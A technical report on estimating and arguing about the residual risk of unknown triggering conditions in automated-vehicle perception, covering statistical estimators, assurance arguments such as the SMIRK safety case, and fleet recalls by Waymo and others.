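Engineers can discover unfamiliar situations by travelling more widely, reading accident reports and talking to people with local knowledge. To find unknown effects, they have to measure the model's errors in situations they thought they understood, for example by searching for subgroups of the data on which it performs poorly.

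Mohseni and colleagues describe the unknown unsafe area in terms of inputs outside the training distribution. This fits the first kind fairly well but leaves out familiar situations that cause errors.

Unfamiliar inputs are hard to recognise automatically. Henriksson and colleagues trained four networks on small photographs of ten kinds of object and tested three methods for rejecting pictures from elsewhere. With the threshold set to reject 95% of pictures from a different collection of photographs, the methods also rejected between 46% and 72% of the familiar ones. For one network, all three methods had to reject more than 97% of the familiar pictures to catch 95% of images of random noise. The test used simple images, but a team should be cautious about using such a detector to count how many unknown scenarios its cars encounter.

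### How exploration works

Engineers explore in three main ways, and each leaves different scenarios hidden.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Long road tests | Real situations, including ones nobody imagined | Rare situations, and errors that nobody notices |
| Randomised simulation | Dangerous combinations of conditions the engineers have modelled | Anything missing from the simulator |
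| Shadow operation | Disagreements between new software and the driver over a large distance | What would have happened if the new software had been in control |

A scenario that arises on average once in a million kilometres has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first million kilometres of a road test and a 5% chance of not appearing in the first three million. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes a method by Hauer and colleagues for calculating such probabilities for types of scenario. The paper also notes that even unlimited driving may not achieve full coverage if the data collection is flawed. For example, a fleet that is never driven in snow will not record any snow scenarios, however far it travels.

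ISO 21448 suggests varying the parameters of simulated scenarios systematically or at random. A computer can test a million combinations of sun angle, walking speed and road width, but it varies only the parameters engineers have given it. If the simulator does not model headlights reflecting off wet asphalt, no run will reveal an error caused by those reflections. Engineers also assume that the car behaves similarly between neighbouring test values, but *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* reports that this does not hold in general. A camera may work with the sun at 10 and 12 degrees above the horizon but fail at 11 because of a reflection inside the lens.

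Repeating the same simulations after every repair adds little. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call this the pesticide paradox, a term they take from the software tester Boris Beizer. A system that passes a set of tests after repeated debugging is free only of the bugs those tests can find.

In shadow operation, new software runs in a car that a person or an older system is driving. It receives the sensor data and plans actions but doesn't control the car. Engineers look for disagreements, such as the driver braking when the software would have continued. If the model misses a pedestrian who waits at the kerb, the driver may not react either, and in that case the comparison doesn't reveal the error. If the software would have braked earlier than the driver, engineers can only simulate what the car behind would have done.

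Cars also cannot transmit everything they record. Reichenbächer and colleagues, from Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen, want to compress drives in production cars into short descriptions of movement. For example, they approximate a vehicle's motion during one manoeuvre with a six-coefficient polynomial. This is enough to reconstruct how a car cut in, but it leaves out the dark coat and the hedge. Such data would therefore be more useful for finding surprises in planning than in perception.

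### The Good-Turing estimate

Engineers can use the surprises they have already had to estimate how many are still to come. Alan Turing devised a method for this during his wartime codebreaking, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a test fleet logs 2,000 hazardous perception events and engineers sort them into types. Forty of the types appear exactly once. Now take one event out of the log and check whether its type occurs among the other 1,999. It is missing only if the event belongs to one of the 40 types seen once, so this happens for 40 of the 2,000 events. The next event on the road is in almost the same position as the one taken out, because it comes from the same traffic and engineers compare it with a log of nearly the same length. The probability that it will be of a new type is therefore about

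n₁ / N = 40 / 2,000 = 2%

Here n₁ is the number of types seen exactly once, and N is the number of events. The algebra gives the same result. If type j has probability p_j, the expected probability that the next event is new is Σ p_j(1 − p_j)^N. The expected number of types seen exactly once is Σ N p_j(1 − p_j)^(N−1). Dividing this by N gives the first sum with N − 1 in place of N, a negligible difference in a log of 2,000 events. The estimate can be calculated without knowing how many types exist or how common each one is.

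If the fleet has one hazardous event per 10,000 km, it has driven 20 million km, and a new type should arise about once every 500,000 km. The estimate is uncertain because 40 is a fairly small count. If another 15 types appear exactly twice, the 95% range is 1.2% to 2.8% by a standard approximation, which means one new type every 350,000 to 850,000 km.

The estimate depends on several conditions:

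- The fleet has to drive on the same kinds of road and in the same weather as the cars that customers will use.
- The events have to be independent. Thirty errors at the same junction on one afternoon are closer to one event than to thirty.
- Somebody has to notice the hazardous events, because the method cannot account for errors that never enter the log.
- Engineers have to define the types before they sort the events.

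The last condition is easy to abuse. If a team files all 2,000 events under "missed pedestrian", "missed vehicle" and "false object", no type will contain only one event, and the estimate will be zero. Separating every coat colour might produce 400 types with only one event each, and an estimate of 20%. One sensible rule is to put two events in the same type if the same repair would prevent both.

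With that rule, the 2% also approximates the share of hazardous events that would remain after the team repaired every type it had seen. The rate of hazardous events would fall from one per 10,000 km to one per 500,000 km if every repair worked and none created a new weakness.

### Koopman's long tail

Repairs reduce risk more when the risk comes from a few common triggers than when it comes from many rare ones. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two systems that each have an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first has 100 possible surprises, each arising once in 100 million miles. A test of a billion miles reveals each of them about ten times, so with luck the team can repair them all. The second has 100,000 possible surprises, each arising once in 100 billion miles. The same test reveals only 1% of them, and repairing those extends the average distance between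 surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale. Suppose one car has ten triggers that each cause failures at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per km, and another has a thousand that each cause them at 10⁻⁸ per km. The probability that a trigger with rate r stays hidden over a distance d is e^(−rd).

| | Ten triggers at 10⁻⁶ per km | A thousand triggers at 10⁻⁸ per km |
|---|---|---|
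| Total failure rate at the start | 10⁻⁵ per km | 10⁻⁵ per km |
| Expected failures in a million km | 10 | 10 |
| Expected number of different triggers seen | 6.3 | 9.95 |
| Failure rate after repairing everything seen | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ per km | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ per km |
| Reduction after a million km | 63% | 1% |
| Reduction after ten million km | More than 99.9% | 9.5% |

The second team finds and repairs more triggers than the first but barely reduces the risk, so a manager who counted completed repairs would favour the wrong car.

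If every failure in the log has a different cause, that is a warning that much of the risk may remain after the repairs. With exactly ten failures, the chance that all ten have different causes is about 1 in 2,800 for the first car and about 96% for the second. The Good-Turing estimate uses the same information. Its expected value is about 37% for the first car and 99% for the second, close to the share of risk that remains after the repairs.

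Koopman's argument depends on rare triggers making up much of the risk, but his slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". His *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that if rare triggers do make up much of the risk, developers cannot reach acceptable safety simply by driving, finding failures and fixing them. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that even if all the evidence about known hazards is favourable, finding enough unknown hazardous scenarios to be highly confident of safety may cost too much.

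The calculation assumes that each repair removes one trigger, but a broader repair can remove many, including some the team has never seen. If 300 of the thousand triggers involve darkness, and adding a lidar removes them all, the failure rate falls by 30%, even though the team would have seen only about three of them in a million kilometres. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* recommends generalising from observed events to classes of unusual situation, and says that cars also need to detect surprises to stay safe. Koopman later called remote assistance the "unlikely hero" for edge cases, but warned that the industry must take its effectiveness seriously. A remote assistant can help when the car detects that a scene is confusing, but not when the car overlooks a pedestrian and so doesn't request help.

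### Tracking surprises

A team can track how often surprises occur instead of counting their types. Koopman explains the method in *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020). Software engineers have used similar methods for more than 40 years, predicting the number of remaining bugs from the rate at which testers find them.

An incident counts as a surprise only if it reveals a gap in the requirements or something in the world that the designers did not know about. If the software fails to do what its designers specified, the incident is an ordinary defect. Somebody therefore has to analyse each takeover by a safety driver to determine which kind it is. If a test fleet has 60 takeovers in a month and 45 come from known bugs, the other 15 are possible surprises.

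If surprises occur every hour during testing, they will probably keep occurring that often after release. Hourly surprises are very unlikely if none has occurred in hundreds of thousands of hours of testing. Koopman expects the rate will probably never reach zero, so a developer has to set an acceptable rate and show that the car usually responds safely when a surprise occurs.

The reported rate of surprises can fall just because reviewers dismiss strange behaviour that did no harm. It can also rise when the software is unchanged, because something new has appeared on the roads. A team could check its reviewers by secretly adding known surprises to the recordings. If the reviewers recognise only 60% of them and report six surprises per million kilometres, the true rate is probably about ten.

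UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, makes such tracking part of the safety case. Developers define safety performance indicators, measurements with thresholds that show when a claim in the safety case may no longer be true. For example, a developer might claim that new types of hazardous event arise no more than once per 500,000 km. Four new types in the next 500,000 km would cast serious doubt on the claim, because the chance of four or more is about 2% if the claim is true.

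### Comparing two searches

Capture-recapture comes from ecology. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and release them, then make a second catch and see how many are marked. For triggers, two teams search the same system separately. If they find n₁ and n₂ triggers, and m triggers appear on both lists, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one team finds 60 triggers, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The estimated total is 100. Together the teams have found 80, so about 20 remain to be found.

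The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every trigger is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will probably find low sun and neither will think of a rare reflection. Suppose a system has 60 easy triggers, of which each team finds 80%, and 140 hard ones, of which each team finds 5%. Each team then finds 55 triggers on average, and about 39 are on both lists. The formula gives an estimated total of about 78, when the true number is 200. The teams would believe that about seven triggers remained to be found, when there were actually 129.

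This is the same mathematical problem as two sensors that perform poorly in the same encounters. Having the two teams use different methods, such as system-theoretic analysis and subgroup search, should reduce the overlap in what they miss. The result is still a count of triggers, and engineers need to know how often each one arises to calculate the risk.

### Extrapolating from smaller errors

Extreme value methods use near misses or moderate errors to estimate the rate of much worse events. Engineers choose a measure of danger, fit a statistical distribution to its highest values and extend the distribution to the point where harm occurs. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* calls the approach very promising. It reports that Åsljung and colleagues needed much less driving than an ordinary test requires to predict collision rates consistent with traffic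 statistics. Their results depended strongly on the measure of danger they chose.

The shape of the distribution can matter even more. Suppose a perception system misplaces pedestrians by more than 1 m in 1,000 events per million km, and by more than 2 m in 100 of them. Two common types of distribution fit these figures equally well:

| Position error | Exponential distribution | Power law |
|---|---|---|
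| More than 1 m | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| More than 2 m | 100 | 100 |
| More than 4 m | 1 | 10 |
| More than 8 m | 0.0001 | 1 |

If an error of 8 m causes a crash, the estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. More data at 3 m and 4 m would help engineers choose between the distributions, but they will always have to assume the shape of the last part of the curve.

*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) provides some evidence for a power law. It fits one form of the law to driving data from several continents, covering both human drivers and automated cars. The fit is accurate for common behaviour and for rare, dangerous events, and simulations based on it produce crash rates consistent with real statistics. However, the law describes driving behaviour, and a perception model's errors may grow quite differently.

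The risk of missing a pedestrian is particularly difficult to extrapolate from near misses. Extrapolation is reasonable for late braking, because braking that is often slightly late will sometimes be very late. But a detector that usually works well may go straight from a position error of 20 cm to no detection when a pedestrian's dark coat blends into a hedge. Its near misses in ordinary encounters then provide little information about its worst failures.

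### Conservative Bayesian inference

A developer usually has reasons to trust a system before the final road test, such as design reviews and earlier results. In an ordinary Bayesian calculation, the developer has to express this trust as a complete prior covering every possible failure rate, but hardly anyone can justify so much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed largely by researchers at City, University of London, requires only a partial statement of this trust and uses the least favourable prior that fits it.

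Suppose the developer is confident, with probability θ, that the failure rate is no higher than ε. The system passes if its rate is at most r, which is larger than ε. In the worst case, a good system fails at exactly ε and a bad one fails at only just above r, because these two are the hardest to tell apart in a test. After T hours without a failure, the probability that the system meets the limit is then at least

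θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−rT))

For a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures an hour and an ε of 10⁻⁸, reaching 95% takes the following amount of driving:

| Confidence before the test | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million |
| 80% | 17 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 95% | None |

The ordinary test requires 30 million hours of driving. A developer who starts with 90% confidence needs just over a quarter of that, but one who starts with 50% needs slightly more than the full 30 million.

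The method protects against choosing a convenient prior shape but not against overconfidence. In the last row, for example, a developer who claims 95% confidence at the start does not have to test at all. The starting confidence also has to allow for unknown triggers. A starting confidence of 90% based only on how well the car handles known triggers leaves out the risk that the team is trying to estimate. The developer also may not count test results as failure-free hours if they were already used to support the starting confidence.

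### Recent attempts to measure the residual risk

Several recent methods estimate the risk from each scenario and add up the results. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* summarises one by de Gelder and colleagues. Engineers identify the scenarios in the ODD, estimate how often each occurs per hour, simulate the car's response and calculate the expected number of unwanted events. De Gelder and colleagues concluded that identifying all relevant types of scenario needs more research.

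Werling and colleagues likewise estimate the residual risk of BMW's Level 3 system through simulations with randomly varying inputs, and examine how sensitive the result is to those inputs.

Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, uses what it calls a probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often collisions of each severity will occur. The trade outlet EVMagz reports that Kodiak treats areas with little evidence as uncertain instead of making assumptions about them, and compares its estimates with the collision rates of human drivers. Kodiak links the method to ISO 21448. This description of the method comes from the company itself.

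A sum over identified scenarios omits area 3 unless engineers include a separate term for it:

total risk = Σ (rate of scenario × probability of harm in it) + (rate of new types × probability of harm in a new type)

Engineers can use the Good-Turing estimate or a record of past surprises to estimate how often new types of scenario appear. If the risk calculation has no term for unforeseen scenarios, the calculated risk can rise as engineers identify more scenarios, because those scenarios previously counted as zero.

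*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes further research as particularly important for methods that reduce road testing by studying the events leading up to hazardous behaviour, including extreme value analysis. Engineers can also use these methods to learn how the system fails, which is useful even if the final risk estimate is uncertain.

### Can statistics cover what nobody has sampled?

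One objection to all these methods is that the data contain no information about a trigger that never appeared in the sample, so no statistic can set a limit on its risk.

Engineers can put an upper bound on the combined rate of unseen triggers without knowing the rate of each one. They cannot learn from driving logs that a kangaroo will confuse the detector if the fleet has never met one. But if the fleet drives 10 million km without a new type of hazardous event, they can conclude with 95% confidence that all the unseen types together occur less than once every 3.3 million km, however many types there are.

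A risk estimate based on test driving is valid only if future driving resembles the test. A driving log from 2015 contained no rental e-scooters, so no calculation based on it could have predicted how a detector would respond to them. The same limit applies to a new city, a new road sign or a retrained model. Engineers can widen the sample and watch for changes, but for conditions outside the sample they have to rely on design measures, such as reducing speed when the car cannot interpret the scene.

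The objection is also stronger for harm than for frequency. In the log with 40 types seen once, the rate of new types was one every 500,000 km. If one in 100 of these new events injured someone, unforeseen types would cause one injury per 50 million km, which is 40% of the limit of one injury per 20 million km in the false-braking example.

But the team can judge how harmful a new type is likely to be only from the 40 single events. Even if none of them injured anyone, the probability of injury could be as high as 7% at 95% confidence. Unforeseen types could then cause one injury every 7 million km, a rate nearly three times the limit. Restaging the 40 events on a test track would show more precisely how dangerous those types are, but the next new type may be worse than any of them.

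## Deciding on release and monitoring vehicles in use

Before a car is released for sale, the manufacturer has to combine the estimate of the remaining risk with test results, requirements and the reasons for the design in an assurance argument, because even a careful estimate is not enough on its own. An assessor then has to judge whether the argument supports release.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

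Slides by the security consultancy NCC Group (2024) define the parts of such an argument. A claim is an assertion the developer wants others to accept, evidence is the basis for the claim, and an argument links the two. A defeater is a reason to doubt the claim.

Suppose a developer claims that an emergency brake detects pedestrians in time in at least 99.5% of encounters. Its evidence is 600 staged encounters without a miss, and its argument is that these encounters resemble those on the road. If nobody in the tests wore a dark coat, the assessor has a defeater, which is a reason to doubt the argument. The developer can run more tests, limit the claim to daylight, or leave the doubt on record and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

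NCC Group asks the decision-maker how confident they are in the claim and what effect it has on the decision. The missing dark coats matter little for a shuttle that runs only at midday, but they could block the release of a car that drives at night.

Compliance with a standard is useful evidence but rarely enough on its own. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that developers of end-to-end AI systems can hardly rely on standards alone, because such new technology lacks validated standards.

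Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the assurance argument, with separate headings for the categories of evidence, the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and evaluating the result. The free preview contains only the headings, but Burton's 2022 paper on machine learning safety, which is openly available, discusses the same subjects.

### Burton's four categories of evidence

Burton divides the evidence for a machine learning system into four categories:

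- Direct measurement of the failure rate, usually on a representative set of tests.
- Evaluation of the model's insufficiencies, including how its errors cluster, which conditions trigger them and how small changes to the input affect it.
- Measures during operation, such as plausibility checks, a second sensor or a lower speed in bad weather.
- Measures during design, such as better training data, another architecture or a narrower ODD.

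No category is normally sufficient by itself. Besides measuring the failure rate, the developer needs to know what causes the errors and whether the tests contained those causes. Burton expresses the combined argument as a formula, which in simplified form is

(E_k ≥ VT_k and OT_k ≥ DC_k, for every property k) ⇒ 1 − λ ≥ AC

As before, E_k is a test result, VT_k its validation target, λ the failure rate and AC the lowest acceptable success rate. OT_k is the share of the related errors caught by measures during operation, and DC_k is the share those measures have to catch. The arrow stands for an inference rather than a proof. Burton calls this step a "leap of faith" and wants the evidence to make it as small as possible.

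An example shows why he sets a required share for each kind of error. Suppose a system is allowed to miss at most 10 pedestrians in 10,000 encounters, and a radar check backs up its camera model.

| Cause of the miss | Missed by the model | Caught by the radar check | Missed by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | 40 | 90% | 4 |
| Pedestrian partly hidden | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| Total | 50 | 76% | 12 |

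The system misses two more pedestrians than allowed. Halving the model's low-light errors would remove 20 of the model's misses but reduce the system's total only to 10. Halving its errors with partly hidden pedestrians would remove just five of the model's misses but reduce the system's total to eight. The errors with partly hidden pedestrians are the better target because the radar check catches so few of them.

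Burton expects developers to repeat this cycle of measuring and improving until the argument is convincing. For many applications, he expects that the argument will never be convincing unless developers demand less of the system, for example by restricting its scenarios.

The safety argument needs both test results and reasoning. A test can show that a system failed in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, which reasoning about the design cannot show. But the developer must also justify the assumptions that the tests resemble real driving, that the requirements are complete and that the radar check does not share the camera's weakness. An assessor should therefore reject an argument that meets every numerical target but leaves any of these assumptions unjustified.

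### SMIRK, an open safety case from 2022

Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for the machine learning component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a simulator. This safety case is a research demonstration and predates ISO/PAS 8800. A newer case study, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, applies ISO/PAS 8800, but to estimating battery charge, which needs no complex sensors.

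The team combined the ISO 21448 process with AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning that calls for 34 documents and other items of evidence. The team limited the ODD to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

SMIRK works in three steps:

1. A radar detects an object and calculates the time to collision.
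2. If that time is below four seconds, a camera model looks for a pedestrian in the latest image.
3. If the model finds one, an out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the detected object resembles the training data. SMIRK brakes at full power only if the monitor accepts it.

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so SMIRK rejects an object if the rebuilding error exceeds a threshold. This is meant to prevent needless braking ("ghost braking") for objects such as cones and boxes. The team rated the driver's chance of controlling the outcome as very low for ghost braking but high for a missed pedestrian, since in that case the driver can still brake. That reasoning suits driver assistance but would fail in a driverless car.

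Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 new images. The table compares the results with the limits in the written requirements.

| Requirement | Limit | Model alone | Model with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
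| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row is a defeater for that conclusion. The written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, but the results section checks against 3%. Under the written limit, the model alone fails the false-positive requirement, and the model with the monitor fails the sequence requirement. One of the two limits is presumably a mistake, and an assessor would have to find out which.

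### The monitor and the construction worker

The results by subgroup reveal a larger problem. The verification images contain three simulated people, each in the same 616 scenarios.

| Person | Missed by the model alone | Missed with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Most of the missed children were more than 80 m away, beyond the distance the requirements cover. But the monitor added 2,762 misses, all within 50 m, and 2,546 of these were of the worker. If he appears in a third of the close images, as the identical scenarios imply, SMIRK missed him in more than 8% of them, which is over the 7% limit even though the average of 3.2% is within it.

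Borg and colleagues label this subgroup "males", which suggests the wrong cause. In an earlier test with a man in business casual clothes, the monitor raised the number of misses only from 99 to 109. The training data contained two men and a woman in ordinary clothes but no construction worker, so the monitor probably rejected the construction worker because of his appearance. Drivers can also expect to meet construction workers on the road.

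This failure happens because an unfamiliar object stops SMIRK from braking, whereas in many systems it makes the car more cautious. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it also continues to reject it, whatever later images show. The project's log of erroneous behaviour covers hidden pedestrians, distant children and the monitor's poor results at close range, but not the worker.

Tests of the complete system gave better results. SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started 15 m and 20 m from the car. Four scenarios included the worker, and none ended in a collision. SMIRK never braked for the simple shapes. These tests covered every pair of conditions but only 25 of 2,430 possible combinations, so they do not rule out the error seen in the image results.

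Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever install the brake in a real vehicle. They acknowledge that the simulated scenes have little variety, that every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and that nobody has systematically examined how the safety case would carry over to a real car. Their industrial partners were also very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability. The project's value is that outsiders can check its numbers and find such problems.

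### Averages, particular groups and traffic law

An assessor who looked only at SMIRK's average would accept a brake that works worse for road workers. Koopman and Widen object to defining safety by average risk for this reason. They imagine automated cars that halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. For example, if 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians died before, 10 occupants and 40 pedestrians would die afterwards. Pedestrians would then account for most of the remaining deaths, even though the average risk is much lower.

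Their second objection is legal. They cite a US recall of a driving automation system that its developers had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Even if a study showed that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions, people would probably consider it unreasonable to automate a traffic offence.

Some harm also falls outside the usual definitions of safety. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, 11 of them near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine may harm people waiting for help without hitting anyone. Koopman and Widen therefore propose to define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints. One would limit total risk, and others could limit the risk to particular groups or require vehicles to obey traffic law.

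A defender could answer that the standards do not define safety as an average. ISO 26262 calls a risk unreasonable if society finds it morally unacceptable, and ISO 21448 rules out known scenarios that expose particular groups to unreasonable risk. Engineers can write traffic rules into the specification like any other requirement. The defender could add that constraints from every affected group may conflict, and that engineers are in a poor position to choose between them.

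ISO 21448 deals better with poor performance on particular groups of people than with illegal driving. An assessor can already use it to demand separate results for road workers, although a developer can use the word "known" to avoid the issue by not measuring them. Rolling stops are harder to exclude because an insufficiency has to contribute to hazardous behaviour, and a car that rolls through only when it correctly detects an empty junction may not create a hazard. In that case, a regulator has to prohibit the offence or the developer has to exclude it in its own requirements.

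Koopman and Widen also expect companies that focus on compliance to choose the cheapest reading of any definition, which is a good reason to make the constraints explicit. An assessor can do this without waiting for new definitions by requiring the assurance argument to include a separate claim for each vulnerable group and each important traffic rule.

### Monitoring after release

Clause 13 of ISO 21448 and clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 cover the operation phase. The headings in the ISO/PAS 8800 clause follow the order of the work: planning, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, safety measures, collection of field data, evaluation of field risk, and countermeasures. Countermeasures include retraining, followed by renewed validation, approval and deployment.

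ISO 21448 (SOTIF) and UL 4600 (autonomous products) differ in how much developers are expected to know at release. According to Koopman and Widen, ISO 21448 allows for later improvement but presumes that the car is free of unreasonable risk when sales begin. UL 4600 allows for this expectation to be quite uncertain and requires developers to check it with safety performance indicators and field feedback.

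The assumptions in the assurance argument determine what a manufacturer should log:

| Assumption | What to log | Response if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger is rare | Encounters with it, by distance and region | Recalculate the risk and restrict the ODD if it is too high |
| The model seldom misses anyone | Late detections, and objects that only another sensor found | Look for a new trigger |
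| The runtime monitor catches dangerous errors | True alarms, false alarms and errors without an alarm | Change the monitor or its threshold |
| The car stays within its ODD | Every departure from the ODD and how the car responded | Improve the detection of its limits |

Each entry also needs the software version, because an update can change any of these rates.

Missed detections are the hardest errors to log, because the vehicle records no problem when its model fails to detect a pedestrian. Engineers can find some of them by working back from late detections. If the model first detects a woman at 15 m, they can trace her back through the recording and find that she was in view from 40 m. To find pedestrians the model never detects, the manufacturer has to keep a random sample of recordings and have human reviewers or a stronger offline model check them.

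*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor, FAME, that checks a model's behaviour against formal safety specifications while it runs. Developers use the logged violations to refine the model or the specifications, since either may be wrong. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving AI safety requirements from sources including insufficiencies that engineers find during operation.

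Restricting the ODD is usually the right first response to a dangerous trigger, because retraining takes time. Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles in three months of 2026, or roughly 550,000 miles a day. Suppose engineers discover a trigger that arises once in 10 million miles and makes the car fail half the time. If a new model takes eight weeks to train, test and approve, the fleet at that rate will drive about 31 million miles in the meantime, encounter the trigger about three times and probably fail once or twice.

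Retraining is worthwhile if the logs point to a weakness that more data could remove. The manufacturer then has to repeat its tests and revise the safety argument before it deploys the new model. It may also have to revise the argument if the software stays the same but the traffic, weather or service area changes.

### One condition across a whole fleet

Recall reports from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) show how a single condition can affect every car with the same software. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio slowed at a flooded road with a 40 mph limit but drove into the water, which swept it away (The Washington Times, 2026). Nobody was injured.

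Waymo restricted its operations on the same day. According to the recall report published by NHTSA (2026), the company used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads with a raised risk of flooding. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later. According to a letter from NHTSA (2026), the recall affected 3,791 vehicles and the final remedy was still under development.

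Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports an estimated defect rate of 100%. When a recall is for a badly made part, often only some of the cars have the defect. Here, every car ran software that might drive into standing water, although very few had encountered any. The car in the incident slowed before it entered the flood, which suggests that it had recognised something unusual. The cause may therefore be how it judged the water's depth or the rule for what to do next, rather than a failure to detect the water.

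The school bus recall involved a rule that prioritized moving out of other vehicles' way over waiting for the bus. Waymo's cars were passing buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing or stop arm extended. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company knew of 12 citations for this between 25 September and 14 November 2025. It updated the software between 5 and 17 November to remove that priority, which ISO 21448 would class as an insufficiency of specification.

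NHTSA had opened an inquiry on 17 October, and on 10 December Waymo told the agency of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB, which investigates accidents separately, is examining further incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026, about eight weeks after the update. It has not established whether these had the same cause as the earlier ones, but the update did not end the problem.

The citation record can also be used to estimate how long it takes to confirm a fix. Twelve citations in 51 days is about one every four days. At that rate, there would have been only a 5% chance of 13 days without a citation, so two weeks without one would have been good evidence of some improvement. Waymo would have needed about 127 days without a citation to show that the rate had fallen to a tenth of its earlier level. Both figures assume a steady rate, which school holidays would interrupt.

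Waymo's safety board approved another recall on 8 June 2026, this time over freeway construction zones. The planned remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) combines software that avoids these zones, software that recognises when the car is already in one, and new operating procedures. According to a later filing with NHTSA, dated 2 July, driving through such a zone at speed increases the potential for collisions.

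Waymo's earlier recalls followed a collision with a utility pole in 2024 and minor crashes with obstacles such as gates and chains in 2025. The second recall covered more than 1,200 vehicles, according to the Miami Herald. The fleet had roughly tripled by the time of the flood recall a year later. If each car drives the same distance, a fleet three times as large encounters any rare condition three times as often, so a manufacturer that expands quickly has less time to respond to each new trigger.

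A Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco drove into the back of an articulated bus. Koopman and Widen explain that the car had detected both halves of the bus, but its tracking software followed the front half and ignored the rear. As in the Tempe crash, the sensors supplied the necessary information, but software later discarded it. Any car with the same tracker could have made the same mistake behind a similar bus.

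Tesla's driver-assistance system was involved in at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, which caused 15 injuries and one death. Koopman and Widen note that the eventual recall addressed factors common to the crashes rather than a single reproducible error. The system had operated outside its intended conditions and had done too little to keep drivers attentive. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla's supervised driving software performs in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, which are familiar triggering conditions for a camera.

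An investigation does not by itself establish an insufficiency. NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, as Palyekar reported for Reuters. A child can step out too late for any driver to stop, so to classify the event, investigators need to know when the child came into view and when the car detected them.

### What regulators require

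US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA does not approve an assurance argument before sale. Its binding safety standards consist mainly of tests for conventional features, and Koopman and Widen call compliance with them necessary but not sufficient. NHTSA can demand a recall for a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. It has not historically weighed such a defect against a vehicle's overall safety record, so Waymo still had to recall cars that pass school buses despite its low rate of serious crashes. States can add their own conditions, as California did when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways.

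Many other countries require approval before sale. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping. It requires manufacturers to demonstrate their safety processes to an approval authority, and each car to record when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. These records help establish whether the driver or the system was in control before a crash, but they contain too little about the scene to identify a new triggering condition.

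The European Union adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 for fully automated vehicles in August 2022. To obtain type approval, a manufacturer has to operate a safety management system, submit its safety analysis, pass tests and report on safety after the vehicles enter service. The regulation gives an indicative acceptance criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, although a manufacturer may justify another measure. Test driving alone could hardly demonstrate a rate this low, so applicants have to rely largely on other evidence in their assurance arguments.

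## Using the same approach for AI outside cars

European type approval gives the assessor of a driverless car a fixed product, a described ODD and an indicative limit on risk. Assessors of other AI systems often lack some or all of these, but they can ask the same questions about triggers, exposure and untested conditions. These questions are easiest to answer when the AI performs one narrow task inside a machine.

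### ISO/IEC TR 5469

For other industries, the nearest equivalent of ISO/PAS 8800 is the technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024). ISO published it jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which also publishes IEC 61508. The report offers guidance and sets no requirements. Ladkin (2024) says in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts may still take such guidance as evidence of what the profession considers good practice.

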